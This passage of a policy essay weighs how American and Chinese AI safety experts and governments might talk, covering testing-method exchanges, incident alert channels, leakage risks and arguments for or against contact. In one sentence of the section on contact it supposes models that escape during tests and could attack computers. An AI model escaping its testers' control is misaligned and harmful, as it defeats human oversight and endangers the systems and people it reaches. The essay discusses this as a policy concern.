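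These rules might make the two-day workshop rather dull, because participants who can discuss only published accounts could learn much of the material by reading at home. The workshop is worth the expense mainly if the simulation reveals a misunderstanding, or if the people who run these tests get to know each other well enough to call when something goes wrong.

### Proposals for the official dialogue

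Governments face many of the same problems. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip export controls out of its talks with Beijing in September 2026. Kimmel agrees that export controls belong in economic channels. Keeping the subjects apart makes it harder for Beijing to demand chips in return for discussing safety.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that each government take safety measures in parallel, without making them conditional on the other side's measures or on a concession. Brookings endorses this approach. It removes a reason to offer Beijing concessions in return for its participation. It also gives up a bargaining tool, since a government that will test its models anyway cannot offer those tests in exchange for Chinese tests.

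Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods needs limits like those for the workshop. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details. The two sides should also settle access to models early. The Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a proper safety assessment, but people in Washington can easily interpret the request as an attempt to obtain technology.

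The planned incident alerts could themselves leak information, because an alert may reveal to a rival what a model can do. A narrow definition of a serious incident and a short standard form would limit this risk. According to EconoTimes, no such definition was public as of mid-November, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

Even a well-designed channel may go unused. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect him. Enthusiasm may be limited in Washington too. The Straits Times reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

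Kimmel also wants governments to invite public comments before the talks, as the US government did for a new trade board. Companies and scientists could then contribute without accepting anyone's hospitality, and if the comments were published, readers could see who argued for what. Chinese experts would probably find it risky to respond to a US government request, so their own government would need to ask them separately.

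The Asia Society urges American officials to engage with China's network of safety experts, which it says they have not seriously done. However, treating CnAISDA as CAISI's equivalent would give it a status its work does not yet justify. American testers could instead meet the member institutions that test models. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to assign its testing to a smaller, stronger group of these institutions.

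### Three positions on contact

Some critics would avoid contact altogether. Kimmel summarises the hawkish argument that talks make Beijing look responsible and delay binding rules, while Beijing concedes nothing. Avoiding contact would prevent leaks at dialogues and spare Chinese experts some suspicion, but it would not close larger channels for leaks, such as distillation and hiring.

A government could enforce a policy of avoiding Chinese AI institutions only by restricting private researchers. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute, considers it unthinkable that Western governments would restrict them as much as China has. The case for staying away is strongest for public appearances at state conferences and weaker for closed discussions of models that escape during tests, since an escaped model could attack computers in China or the West.

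Others would leave the subject to governments, because officials can protect classified information, make commitments and answer to their legislatures. But the Asia Society finds that in both countries, expertise in advanced models and the authority to act often belong to different people. It says the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration mainly because it relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff.

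Official talks are also easy to suspend. China stopped several dialogues, including one on climate change, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022. Leaving AI talks to governments does little to prevent legitimation, because a presidential summit gives Beijing far more prestige than an academic meeting.

The remaining option is to keep expert talks and impose rules on them. Such talks can last for years; in Brookings' *From Geneva*, a participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue described seven years of experience with it. China-US Focus expects the most productive discussions of military AI, especially those about practice, to remain non-governmental. However, long-running or productive talks have not necessarily made anyone safer.

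The rules also depend heavily on honesty, because outsiders cannot hear participants' private conversations. Still, this is the most convincing of the three positions for small closed meetings that cover a narrow subject and leave decisions to governments. Such meetings give officials access to expertise they lack. Organisers can easily remove much of the publicity and some of the leakage, but they can do little about the state's power to choose and question Chinese participants.
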